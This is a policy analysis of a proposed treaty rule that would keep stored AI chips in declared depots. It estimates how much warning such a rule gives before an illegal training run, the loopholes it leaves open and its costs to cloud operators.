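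The data center's power use would rise later. H100 servers draw about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so installing and testing 5,000 chips a day would add about 6 megawatts each day. If outside analysts noticed the increase once it passed 30 megawatts, that would be on day 7. They might need access to the site's own meters as well as the grid's, because power from on-site turbines need not pass through a utility's meter. xAI has turned to such turbines for Colossus 2, a gigawatt-scale successor to the Memphis cluster, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

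The next table uses the depot that ships 10,000 chips a day. The days of detection are assumptions, with three days allowed for satellites.

| First signal | Day noticed | Warning before a 10^24 run ends | Warning before the cluster is complete | Warning before a 10^26 run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks at the depot gate | 0 | 20 days | 36 days | 56 days |
| Satellite photographs of the depot | 3 | 17 days | 33 days | 53 days |
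| Power use at the data center | 7 | 13 days | 29 days | 49 days |

Without a depot, analysts would have no trucks to see. Installation would begin two days sooner, analysts would notice the extra power on day 5, and a 10^24 run would end on day 18, which also gives 13 days of warning. In this example, a depot with a working gate monitor therefore adds a week of warning, two days from the journey and five from noticing sooner.

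The gain in warning time could be larger against a more patient owner. To avoid an early power signal, the owner could leave every chip switched off until crews had installed the last one on day 22, then test them all together. Analysts watching only the meters would have 14 days' warning before the cluster was ready, while those watching the gate would still have 36. The owner would give up the early start for secrecy, but a gate monitor would still detect the build.

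A depot is much less informative if it is busy for legitimate reasons. If it normally sends out three trucks a day with proper notice, an inspector comparing the loads with the register would notice two extra trucks, but someone looking at satellite photographs probably would not.

Governments would then have to decide what to do, and 20 days is not long for that. Three European governments needed nine days just to condemn Iran's first underground cascade. If governments began by requesting clarification, as Baker and colleagues suggest, the owner could use up most of that time by promising documents and disputing the count.

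A faster response would need agreement in advance. If inspectors could reach any cluster within 12 hours, as Scher and colleagues want, they could ask to enter the suspected hall on the first or second day. Governments would learn more from a refusal than from another week of satellite photographs. The draft by Scher and colleagues also provides for sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of dangerous AI projects. Sanctions would be unlikely to change a government's mind within 20 days. Cutting the power to a data center would work in time, but doing so in another country could start a war, and few leaders would want to risk that over unexplained trucks.

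Domestic violations would be easier to stop. If a company emptied its depot without permission, its own government could send police to the hall or order the utility to cut the hall's power, perhaps within a day or two. The same week of extra warning is therefore worth more against a company than against a state. Against a state, it is worth most when the feared training run is long. A government that saw trucks leave on day 0 would have 56 days before a 10^26 run finished, enough time for inspections and extensive negotiation.

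## What routes to more computing power would a depot rule leave open?

A depot gives extra warning only about the chips stored in it. In late 2026, perhaps a tenth of the AI computing power sold so far is in storage, and most of the rest is already running. An owner who wanted to train an illegal model could instead use installed chips or take delivery of new ones.

### How many chips are stored, moving and installed

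No large cloud company appears to publish a count of its uninstalled chips, so any estimate has to start from sales. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take two.

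CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said "within weeks". The time from sale to use is probably longer, because Nvidia may book a sale when its chips reach a server manufacturer, before any cloud company has them.

Those totals are a year old. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents. At that pace, they reached about 8 million in the third quarter of 2026, which brings the total sold to about 39 million.

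Other figures roughly agree. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 16 million sold by September 2025 would grow to about 42 million in a year. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly data-center revenue of $107.6 billion. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of AI computing capacity. If it also supplied two-thirds of the 8 million, it earned about $20,000 per H100-equivalent, including networking equipment. The H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022, and computation has become cheaper since.

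The table divides the 39 million into three pools. It assumes that assembly, shipping and installation take six weeks, and that a chip delayed longer than that spends the extra time in storage.

| Average time from sale to use | Installed | In transit or being installed | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 36 million | 3.7 million | Almost none |
| One quarter | 31 million | 3.7 million | 4.3 million |
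| Two quarters | 25 million | 3.7 million | 11 million |

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the 2025 totals, mostly gives 90 percent ranges that span a factor of two. It also measures H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed instead of 16-bit speed, though that usually makes little difference. The stored column leaves out repair spares and retired chips.

Company disclosures don't settle which row is right. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as TechRadar reported. He blamed a lack of "warm shells" (buildings with power and cooling ready) but did not say how many chips were waiting. Microsoft has since nearly halved its dock-to-live time in its largest regions, which should shrink the stockpile. But the International Energy Agency reported in November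 2026 that power supply was barely keeping up with AI data centers, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). The middle row seems as reasonable a guess as any.

On that guess, about 11 percent of the computing power sold is in storage. Most of it probably belongs to very few owners. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they own the same share of stored chips, together they have about 3 million H100-equivalents in storage.

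A stock of 4.3 million chips is small compared with the 31 million installed, but it is enough for 43 clusters of 100,000 chips, the size used in the earlier examples. A depot rule would therefore cover enough chips to matter, but a violator may not need any of them.

### Chips that are already running

The installed pool is about seven times the size of the stored one, and its owners can change its use without moving any chips. Much of it runs finished models for users, which is called inference, but the same chips can usually train models too. Switching them from inference to training would not violate even a cap on installed chips, because the number installed would stay the same.

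OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and split its computing that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development. The inference half comes to about 870,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many H100s would perform 10^26 operations in less than three and a half days and 10^24 in under an hour. These times are optimistic because chips that serve users are spread over many sites and networks. But matching the example cluster would take only 100,000 of them, about 11 percent of the inference half.

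OpenAI might not have to take any chips from its users to do a large training run. Epoch estimated that most of the company's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer in that position could postpone some experiments and use those chips for the large run.

The main deterrent to diverting inference chips is lost income. Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), so idle inference chips should be hard to find. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's first Colossus data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is at most $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium. At $50,000 a year each, diverting 100,000 H100-equivalents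 for the 29 days that a 10^26 run takes would cost no more than about $400 million in lost rent. Buying 100,000 H100s at the 2022 price would cost $3.4 billion, not counting the building.

The deal also gave one developer the use of another's cluster without any chips leaving a depot. A treaty that capped each company's computing power would have to count all the chips a company used, whether rented or owned, or a company at its limit could exceed the cap by renting.

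A rule on stored chips can't stop operators from training new models on chips already in use. Inspectors would have to check what those chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would first have them check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some inspection visits.

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about limiting how fast data can flow in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. That connection is fast enough for text to and from users but too slow for gradients, the corrections to a model that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could enforce the limit through physical access and monitoring, without reading the owner's code.

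Scher and Thiergart focus on the first, largest stage of training, and say an agreement may later have to cover what follows it. Their limit might work less well against reinforcement learning, in which a model practices by producing large numbers of answers, because much of that work looks like inference.

Until such checks exist, a depot rule adds almost nothing against an owner with a large installed base. If the checks worked, the rule would be more useful, because stored chips would fall outside the checks and so become more attractive to a violator.

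### New chips from the factory

The third-quarter output of about 8 million H100-equivalents comes to 87,000 a day, so the world produces enough for the example cluster in a little over a day. A company that buys a tenth of the output, roughly Meta's share of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, would receive enough for the cluster in 11 or 12 days.

Output is still rising. Nvidia forecasts close to $130 billion in revenue for its next quarter, up from $115.8 billion (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). The supply of Google's chips is growing faster. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments (Josh You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

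New chips have no reason to pass through a depot if their powered slots are ready. The model rule lets them go directly from factory to data center, and a ban on that would only add a pointless stop. But it also gives them 30 days to make the trip. The number of chips on the road at any moment equals daily output multiplied by the length of the journey:

87,000 × 30 ≈ 2.6 million H100-equivalents

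That is about a month's production, and all of it could lawfully be outside both depots and data centers. The buyer with a tenth of world output could have 260,000 in transit, more than twice the example cluster.

The figure is a ceiling, since most deliveries should take much less than a month. If the average journey took five days, only about 430,000 chips would be in transit worldwide. Negotiators could lower the ceiling to 870,000 by cutting the allowance to ten days, with extensions for customs delays and other genuine problems. START I's 30-day allowance suited missiles because the two sides moved relatively few of them, but so many chips leave the factory that the same allowance creates a large reserve.

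A shorter allowance would still not stop a data center from receiving more chips than the cap permits. To prevent that, a treaty would need delivery permits. A factory could then release chips only to a named site with room under its cap, and the site would have to confirm their arrival. This would be easier because production is concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the specialized memory they need. The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

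A depot rule would still be useful with delivery permits in force, because other governments can cut off new chips more easily than stored ones. If a country that depends on imports began building an illegal cluster, exporters could halt its deliveries within days but could do nothing about the chips already in its warehouses. The argument is weaker for countries that make their own chips, as China does through Huawei.

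After a breakout began, the depot rule would also give inspectors a record of how many chips the owner had in reserve.

### Chips that nobody declared

A rule about declared depots can't delay the use of chips that inspectors don't know exist. Smuggling gives the best indication of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, or about 2 million of 20 million H100-equivalents.

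Even the low estimate is almost three times the number of chips in the example cluster. But chips that evaded American export controls are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, and many may be running in ordinary commercial data centers. China could declare them if it joined a treaty, perhaps in return for an amnesty. The estimate is better evidence of how poorly exporters can track chips after a sale than of how many a government could hide from inspectors.

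It's hard to say whether a treaty would do better than export controls. Inspectors would have access to sites in the importing country, while American officials mostly don't. But a government that wanted to cheat could use its police and customs service to protect a hidden stockpile, whereas smugglers have to evade or bribe the authorities.

Owners might also keep chips in groups too small to report. The model rule exempts stocks of up to 16 H100-equivalents. The newer GB300 matches about 2.5 H100s, so the exemption covers only six of them. A complete 72-chip rack comes to about 180 H100-equivalents, more than 11 times the limit. Hiding these chips in exempt groups would mean breaking up the racks that make them valuable, so small groups are mainly a concern for older servers.

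Finding undeclared chips would require intelligence work and a registry that tracks each chip from the factory. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records with power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Chips in storage use no electricity, so power monitoring would miss them, but supply-chain records could reveal them if the maker had sold more chips to a country than were declared there.

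The depot rule would help once someone found the chips. If a whistleblower led inspectors to 5,000 servers in a furniture warehouse, their location alone would be a violation, as it was for missiles under START I. A registry that recorded every chip's location would help almost as much, since the servers would be missing from it or listed somewhere else.

### Several sites, one training run

Advances in distributed training could let separate groups of chips in many data centers train one model together. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run this way. They therefore think that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for large secret data centers, and that inspectors may need to monitor fairly small sites.

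The sites lose some efficiency because data moves more slowly between buildings than inside one. The loss depends heavily on how often they exchange results. Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, over a link that carries a trillion bits a second. Sending one 16-bit correction for every parameter takes 16 seconds. If the sites stopped to exchange corrections after every ten-second step, they would be idle for more than 60 percent of the run, compared with less than 2 percent if they did so once every 100 steps. But the two copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, so the same number of operations might produce a worse model.

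These figures are invented, and the real efficiency loss for a run across 10 or 20 sites is uncertain, but it would have to be very large to rule the method out. If 100,000 H100s on one site need 29 days for 10^26 operations, the same chips scattered over several sites would need about 42 days with a 30 percent loss and about 59 days with a 50 percent loss. Either loss would slow a violator by much more than the two days that a quickly emptied depot adds.

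The model depot rule also has a gap for linked sites. It requires 100 kilometers between a depot and any data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a depot could legally be next to several linked data centers of 5,000 each. Negotiators could lower the threshold, though each reduction would leave fewer places to put a depot, or they could treat data centers with fast links between them as one site.

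The more important protection is to apply the cap to an owner's total across all sites. A company with 20 sites of 5,000 H100s should count as having 100,000. Limits on the data passing between sites would help for the same reason as limits on inference chips, and inspectors could still allow enough data transfer for ordinary business. With these rules in place, the depot rule would work the same way for scattered sites as for a single large one. The owner would need to send more trucks to more places, which might make the movement easier to notice.

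### When slots are scarcer than chips

All the estimates of delay assume that an owner has empty powered slots for the stored chips, which may be unusual in late 2026. If every new chip needed as much power per unit of computing capacity as a GB300, the third quarter's output would require about 6 gigawatts of new slots, not counting cooling. Microsoft, one of the largest builders, was adding about one gigawatt a quarter in mid-2026.

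Morales reports 93 large planned "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. On the same assumptions, that capacity could power about 66 million H100-equivalents, more than everyone has bought so far. But if sales kept growing at their recent pace, new chips would use all of it in little more than a year.

An owner without empty slots can use stored chips only by removing others, which can still be worthwhile if the stored chips are newer. A hall with 125 megawatts for 100,000 H100s could instead power about 66,000 GB300s, which have the computing power of roughly 165,000 H100s. That is a gain of 65 percent, but the hall would need different cooling, and the old chips would be offline while crews replaced them. The swap makes more sense as a planned upgrade than as a way to gain computing power quickly.

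A cap on the number of chips would miss the upgrade, because the hall would hold a third fewer chips after it. The cap should count H100-equivalents instead.

Commercial owners lose money on both idle chips and empty slots, so they will rarely have large numbers of both at once, because they would install the chips. A company that left 100,000 accelerators in crates beside a finished, powered hall would raise questions with or without a depot rule.

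A treaty could change this by requiring cuts. If it required owners to halve their installed computing power, between 15 and 16 million H100-equivalents would come out of service on the middle estimate, each leaving an empty powered slot. The stored pool would grow from about 4 million to about 20 million, more than would still be running, and there would be enough empty slots to reinstall most of it.

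Under a treaty like that, stored chips would be the largest and most convenient reserve for a breakout, so a depot rule would matter much more. It would also need to be paired with a limit on powered slots, similar to New START's ceiling on launchers. Owners would have to remove the electrical and cooling equipment from the vacated halls or fill the halls with something other than AI chips. Anyone who then took chips out of a depot would first have to build somewhere to run them.

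## What would a depot rule cost cloud operators?

Most chips would never enter a depot, because operators try to install them as soon as they arrive. The rule would mainly affect repair spares and new chips waiting for powered slots. Repair spares should cost operators very little, because a few hundred on site would keep a cluster of 100,000 chips running. Delays to new chips would cost more. If the rule delayed 100,000 H100s by a week, the chips would lose about $15 million in value, and the lost rent could be considerably more.

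### Faults that need a new chip

Most faults don't require a spare chip, because a restart clears them. The best-known failure figures, from Meta's 2024 report on its language model Llama 3, combine these faults with ones that do require a spare. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and recorded 419 unplanned interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory another 72. Together, these come to about nine interruptions a year for every 100 chips, which people often quote as a 9 percent failure rate. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that Meta counted interrupted jobs rather than replaced chips. Most memory errors clear once the chip switches to a spare row of memory and restarts.

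Zeoli prefers the replacement records of Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days (0.36 percent a year) and two of 608 H100s in 146 days (0.82 percent a year). With so few replacements, these rates are uncertain. The H100 count is consistent with any true rate from about 0.1 to 3 percent a year. Delta also uses its chips less heavily than a company training a large model would. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) puts the utilization of its A100s at around 51 percent.

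Error counts are a poor guide to how many spares an operator needs, because a single chip can produce many errors. Cui and colleagues counted 63,253 errors on Delta's A100s and A40s, a related model, in about two and a half years. One chip produced 99 percent of the 38,905 errors of the most common type.

Other recent figures are higher, but they are less clear about what failed. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. Scaling Meta's interruptions up to 100,000 chips gives almost the same rate, but both figures include faults that a restart would fix. In a 2026 talk, *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith said that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01 percent means failures every day. *ReviveMoE* (2026)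 cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor, but doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to chips, servers or something else.

TweakTown, using figures compiled by Warranty Week (2026), reported that Nvidia paid $894 million in warranty claims in 2025, up from $81 million in 2024. Claims rose from 0.17 percent of sales revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90 percent in the fourth. Because these percentages are based on revenue and include gaming cards, they don't show what share of AI chips broke. The increase is still a reason to review any allowance every year or so.

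### How many spares to allow

The on-site allowance has to last from one delivery of spares to the next:

on-site allowance = daily replacements × days between deliveries + safety margin

At an illustrative replacement rate of 9 percent a year, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 25 new ones a day, or about 173 in each weekly delivery. This rate is deliberately pessimistic because it counts every GPU interruption in Meta's run as a dead chip. An extra week's supply would cover a missed delivery.

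The table applies the formula to three rates. The last row assumes that IBM's upper figure refers to eight-chip servers and that operators remove the entire server from the site when it fails.

| Replacement rate | Chips a day | Weekly supply | Allowance with a week's margin | Share of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 percent of chips a year (Delta's H100s) | 2.2 | 16 | 32 | 0.03% |
| 9 percent of chips a year (illustrative) | 25 | 173 | 346 | 0.35% |
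| 5 percent of servers a month (IBM's upper figure) | 164 | 1,151 | 2,302 | 2.3% |

An allowance of half a percent would cover the first two cases. An operator in the third could ask for daily deliveries, and would then need only about 330 chips on site, enough for a day's supply and a day's margin.

A stock this small is of little use for breakout. Even if an owner found slots for 346 extra chips, they would shorten a 29-day training run by only about two and a half hours. The 2,302 chips in the last row would save about 16 hours. An allowance of 0.35 percent of the roughly 31 million chips installed worldwide would come to about 107,000 chips, but they would be scattered among all the world's data centers.

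New clusters need more spares than old ones. On Delta, most of the severe memory faults appeared during initial testing. One type affected six of 848 chips, which Cui and colleagues think the operators probably replaced. The same share of 100,000 chips would be about 700. A treaty could therefore allow perhaps 1 percent for a new hall's first few months and reduce it afterward. (START I's limit of two spare missiles per type at a mobile base made no such distinction.)

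The treaty would also have to deal with broken chips. Each repair uses a spare and leaves a faulty chip on site, and an operator could build up a reserve by describing working chips as faulty. The simplest answer is for the allowance to cover both spare and faulty chips, and for each delivery truck to take the faulty ones away. The total on site then stays constant between deliveries. The same rule would cover operators who replace a whole eight-chip board when one chip fails, since the other seven usually still work.

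Operators would probably object to the model rule's requirement of 14 days' notice before moving more than 16 H100-equivalents. A standing schedule could cover weekly deliveries, but not accidents. If a cooling leak ruined 500 chips, the operator would use up the spares it had on hand and then wait two weeks for more. Inspectors could waive the notice whenever the broken chips leave first, because a one-for-one replacement adds no computing power.

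Many operators already depend on outside servicing schedules for repairs. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, reports that these schedules were the main limit on how quickly the cluster's servers could be repaired. A weekly delivery from a depot might be no slower, though some operators may get much faster service from their suppliers.

### Spares that are already installed

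Large operators often handle failures without using stored spares. According to *Morphlux* (2025), when a chip fails in one of Google's TPU supercomputers, the system moves a job that spans several racks to a different rack. Users of the cluster in *SIGMA* reserved backup capacity to deal with failures. Jobs can then resume before anyone repairs the faulty hardware.

These backup chips are already in powered slots, so they would count toward a cap on installed chips, and the depot rule would not apply to them. A cap of 100,000 would therefore leave operators fewer than 100,000 chips for useful work. However, exempting the backups from the cap would create a far larger loophole than the on-site allowance. Cui and colleagues project that large jobs would need 5 to 20 percent more capacity than they use, to cover failures. In a cluster of 100,000, that is 5,000 to 20,000 chips that could join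 a training run within minutes.

The cost of counting backup chips comes from the cap rather than the depot rule, and operators could reduce it by making their systems more reliable. Cui and colleagues estimate that if each GPU server were available 99.9 percent of the time, instead of the 99.5 percent they measured, operators would need only a quarter as much extra capacity. Backup chips can also run less urgent work until a failure occurs.

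### What it costs to leave a chip idle

Operators buy early, so new chips often arrive before their slots are ready. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, an analysis of the rental market in early 2026, says that cloud companies respond to tight supply by securing more hardware before prices rise further. The depot rule would still allow this, but operators would have to store the chips in a depot until their slots were ready, instead of in the building they were bought for.

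A chip that costs $40,000 and is written off over five years loses about $22 of value a day, so 100,000 of them lose about $15 million in a week. That price is still reasonable for late 2026. A bare H100 cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), and Zeoli uses $40,000 for an H100 with its share of the server, network and storage. Accountants usually start depreciation only when equipment is ready for use, so a crated chip may show no loss in the accounts, but it still loses value as it ages and newer chips come out.

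A five-year useful life is at the short end of what the largest companies assume. Amazon has cut the life of its data-center equipment from six years to five, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet still use six (李, *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, June 2026). The investor Michael Burry argues that these lives are too long and that the big companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion over three years. Cooper is not persuaded that they are unreasonable (*Hyperscaler depreciation*, 2026). The dispute doesn't matter much here. A six-year life would lower the weekly loss on 100,000 chips to about $13 million, and a three-year life would raise it to about $26 million.

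Lost rent is a better measure of what an operator gives up, and in 2026 it has been the larger figure. In March, H100s rented for $2.35 an hour on one-year contracts, up from $1.70 the previous October, according to SemiAnalysis. Short-term rents have varied more. They rose 22 percent to $3.28 an hour in the month to September 7, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that rents for the newer B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, and that a cloud company could recover the cost of its chips in about nine months.

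The table below uses Zeoli's assumptions that a chip is rented out 70 percent of the time and that an H100 costs $0.40 an hour to run.

| Way of measuring the loss | Per chip per day | 100,000 chips for a week |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 written off over six years | $18 | $13 million |
| $40,000 written off over five years | $22 | $15 million |
| H100 rent at $2.35 an hour, less running costs | $33 | $23 million |
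| B200 rent at $8.92 an hour, before running costs | $150 | $105 million |

The rows are different measures of one loss, so adding rent to depreciation would count part of it twice. The measures differ most for new chips, which earn the most. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 earned about $32,500 in its first year after running costs, or $89 a day, but will earn around $12,000 in each of years four to six. Chips waiting for slots are mostly new, so a delay deprives their owner of income from some of their highest-earning weeks.

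Operators would also bear the cost of leaving the chips and their hall idle. Epoch AI estimates the full cost of a large data center filled with GB200s, including the servers, at $8.5 million a year per megawatt. If GB200 racks draw about as much power as GB300 racks, 100,000 chips need about 189 megawatts. A week of idleness would therefore cost about $31 million, or somewhat less because idle chips use little electricity.

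High rents may not last. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), SpaceX, which now owns xAI, cut its asking rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) from $15.50 an hour to about $11. A few days later, CFi.CN found rents broadly stable but warned that manufacturers might produce chips faster than data centers could install them. If that happened, more chips would need storage, but operators would lose less income on each stored chip.

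### How long the rule would make chips wait

A well-run depot should cause less than a week's delay. The owner starts losing rent only when the slots are ready and the chips haven't arrived. If the first trucks take two days and later deliveries keep pace with the installers, the owner of 100,000 chips loses two days' rent. At $22 per chip per day, that is about $4.4 million, or about 0.1 percent of the $4 billion the chips cost. An owner who knows when the hall will be ready can send the first trucks two days earlier to avoid this loss.

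Construction schedules are seldom that reliable. If electricians finish a week early, the 14-day notice period could keep the chips in the depot for that week, causing the $15 million loss. If they finish late, chips that have already left the depot can wait at the site for up to 30 days under the transit clause. Operators would have good reason to give notice early and use that month as a buffer, and inspectors would then see more chips beside unfinished halls than the rule is meant to allow. It might be fairer to let owners give notice of a two-week window and choose the day later.

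Owners could avoid most of the extra handling by leaving chips at the factory, which the model rule counts as a permitted site. This would work only if the manufacturer had room and was willing to wait. In a shortage, a buyer might worry that the manufacturer would sell the servers to someone else.

### Moving, insuring and guarding the chips

An extra stop means loading and unloading the crates another time, and each truckload of 1,000 H100s is worth about $40 million. The next table estimates the cost of storing 100,000 H100s for three months, split between two depots. All the figures except the cost of two idle days are guesses, meant only to show which items matter.

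| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trucking | 100 loads at $5,000 each | $0.5 million |
| Insurance for the extra journey | 0.1 percent of the chips' value | $4 million |
| Buildings, guards and inspection | $10 million a year per depot | $5 million |
| Two idle days | $22 per chip per day | $4.4 million |
| Total | | $13.9 million |

The total is $139 per chip, or about a third of 1 percent of its price. The insurance premium should cover the expected cost of damage, so the table does not list damage separately. Some of the $5 million is not an extra cost, because the owner would have needed a secure warehouse anyway.

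Storing an old chip in a depot would cost as much as storing a new one, or $200 a year on these guesses. Zeoli reports that A100s still rent for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, about three times what they cost to run. An owner with free slots would keep using them, and an owner without free slots would have a reason to sell or destroy them rather than pay for storage. Either choice would leave fewer old chips in reserve.

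A depot rule would also complicate testing. Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention* describes how the company puts newly arrived and repaired hardware through heat, power and network tests, along with long trial runs to expose early failures. Running these tests before storage would use power that a depot doesn't have, and the servers might need testing again after another truck journey. Testing only after storage would save work, but a defect might stay hidden for months while the warranty ran down. Buyers could ask for warranties that start when a chip is first switched on. Inspectors' test benches could also catch some faults, although a half-hour check would miss those that appear only under long use.

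Operators could reasonably object that a depot would attract thieves. A depot with 50,000 H100s would hold about $2 billion worth of chips, in easily moved servers worth about $320,000 each, and smugglers already pay well for such servers. But a data center holds at least as much value in one place, and xAI's first Colossus site has several times as many chips. A depot is also easier to guard, since few people need to enter and little equipment should leave.

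The risk of military attack is harder to address. The rule would give a rival government the coordinates of a country's spare chips and limit how many places could hold them. Large data centers are easy enough to find without a treaty, but a government might have hoped that its spare chips would survive a war. Spreading them among more depots would reduce the risk but make inspection more expensive.

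### What the register would reveal

Anyone who could read the register of stored chips and the notices would learn what a company has bought and where it is about to expand. A competitor who learned that 100,000 GB300s were leaving for a site in Ohio would have at least two weeks' warning of new capacity there, and might use the time to adjust its prices or approach the same customers.

Outsiders can already estimate some of the information a depot register would contain. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data and argues that investors should get better information about such fleets. Meta was an unusually easy case because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have. Total numbers therefore seem less sensitive than dates, sites and customers. Inspectors could keep those details confidential and publish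 only national totals. Operators could also submit each register entry as a cryptographic fingerprint, which commits them to the entry without revealing it, and disclose only the entries that inspectors chose to check. Inspectors would still need the true number of chips at each depot.

Past disputes suggest operators would fight a depot rule. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that offered big American cloud companies simpler licensing if they kept most of their AI computing in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia said the rule would harm innovation and economic growth, and Oracle argued it would send business to Chinese competitors. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Oracle's argument would be weaker against a treaty that also bound Chinese companies, but operators could make the same complaint about any country that didn't join.

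Companies seem more willing to track chips when tracking is voluntary and useful to them. Nvidia, for example, has developed optional software that helps customers monitor their chips, including their location. An operator might mind a register less if it also helped recover stolen servers.

### Why small operators would pay more

A small cloud company would pay more per chip stored. It would pay for a whole truck to move 500 chips, so trucking would cost $10 a chip instead of $5, based on the earlier guess. A large operator with several sites near a depot could send chips to whichever hall was ready first, while a company with one data center would have to wait until its own was ready.

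Borrowing widens the gap because weaker companies pay higher interest rates. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares a company that borrows at 7 percent with one that pays 15 percent. On a $40,000 chip, a week's interest is about $54 at the lower rate and $115 at the higher one. The weaker borrower is also more likely to need the rent on time. Zeoli notes that lenders often expect repayment within the length of a customer's contract. If a hall opens two weeks late, its owner could therefore owe money before receiving any rent.

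Small operators also have less spare capacity when something breaks. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that half the providers it asked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s were sold out. A sold-out company has nowhere to move a customer whose server fails, so its on-site spares matter more. But at the 9 percent rate, a data center with 1,000 H100s would replace fewer than two chips a week. Two spare eight-chip servers would be plenty, and the model rule exempts stocks of that size.

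Staged chips are harder to exempt. A treaty could let small companies keep up to 1,000 H100-equivalents beside an unfinished hall for, say, 60 days, so many of them would not need a depot. This would be a minor concession under a cap of 100,000 chips, but a serious one under Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations, because 1,000 H100s could perform that many in about 29 days. Inspectors would also have to check who really owned each small company, or a large one could divide its stock among subsidiaries.

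### Who should pay

Making owners pay for storage would give them a reason to keep few spare chips. They would try to time deliveries to match their slots, which would shrink the reserve available for a breakout. Free depots would encourage hoarding, because a company could buy chips early and store them at public expense.

Inspection mostly benefits other countries and the public. If operators paid inspectors directly, they might press for fewer visits, so a small levy on chip sales would be a better way to fund inspections. Suppose inspecting every depot in the world cost $200 million a year, which is a guess. If sales stayed at about 8 million H100-equivalents a quarter, the levy would be about $6 per H100-equivalent. Buyers who never used a depot would pay it too, but they would also benefit if the treaty kept their competitors within the cap.

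Small companies would still need help with storage. A government could run shared depots and charge by the chip, with no minimum, so that a company storing 500 chips would pay the same rate as one storing 50,000. It could also combine small loads on one truck. Large operators would be subsidizing their competitors to a small extent, and would probably complain about it.
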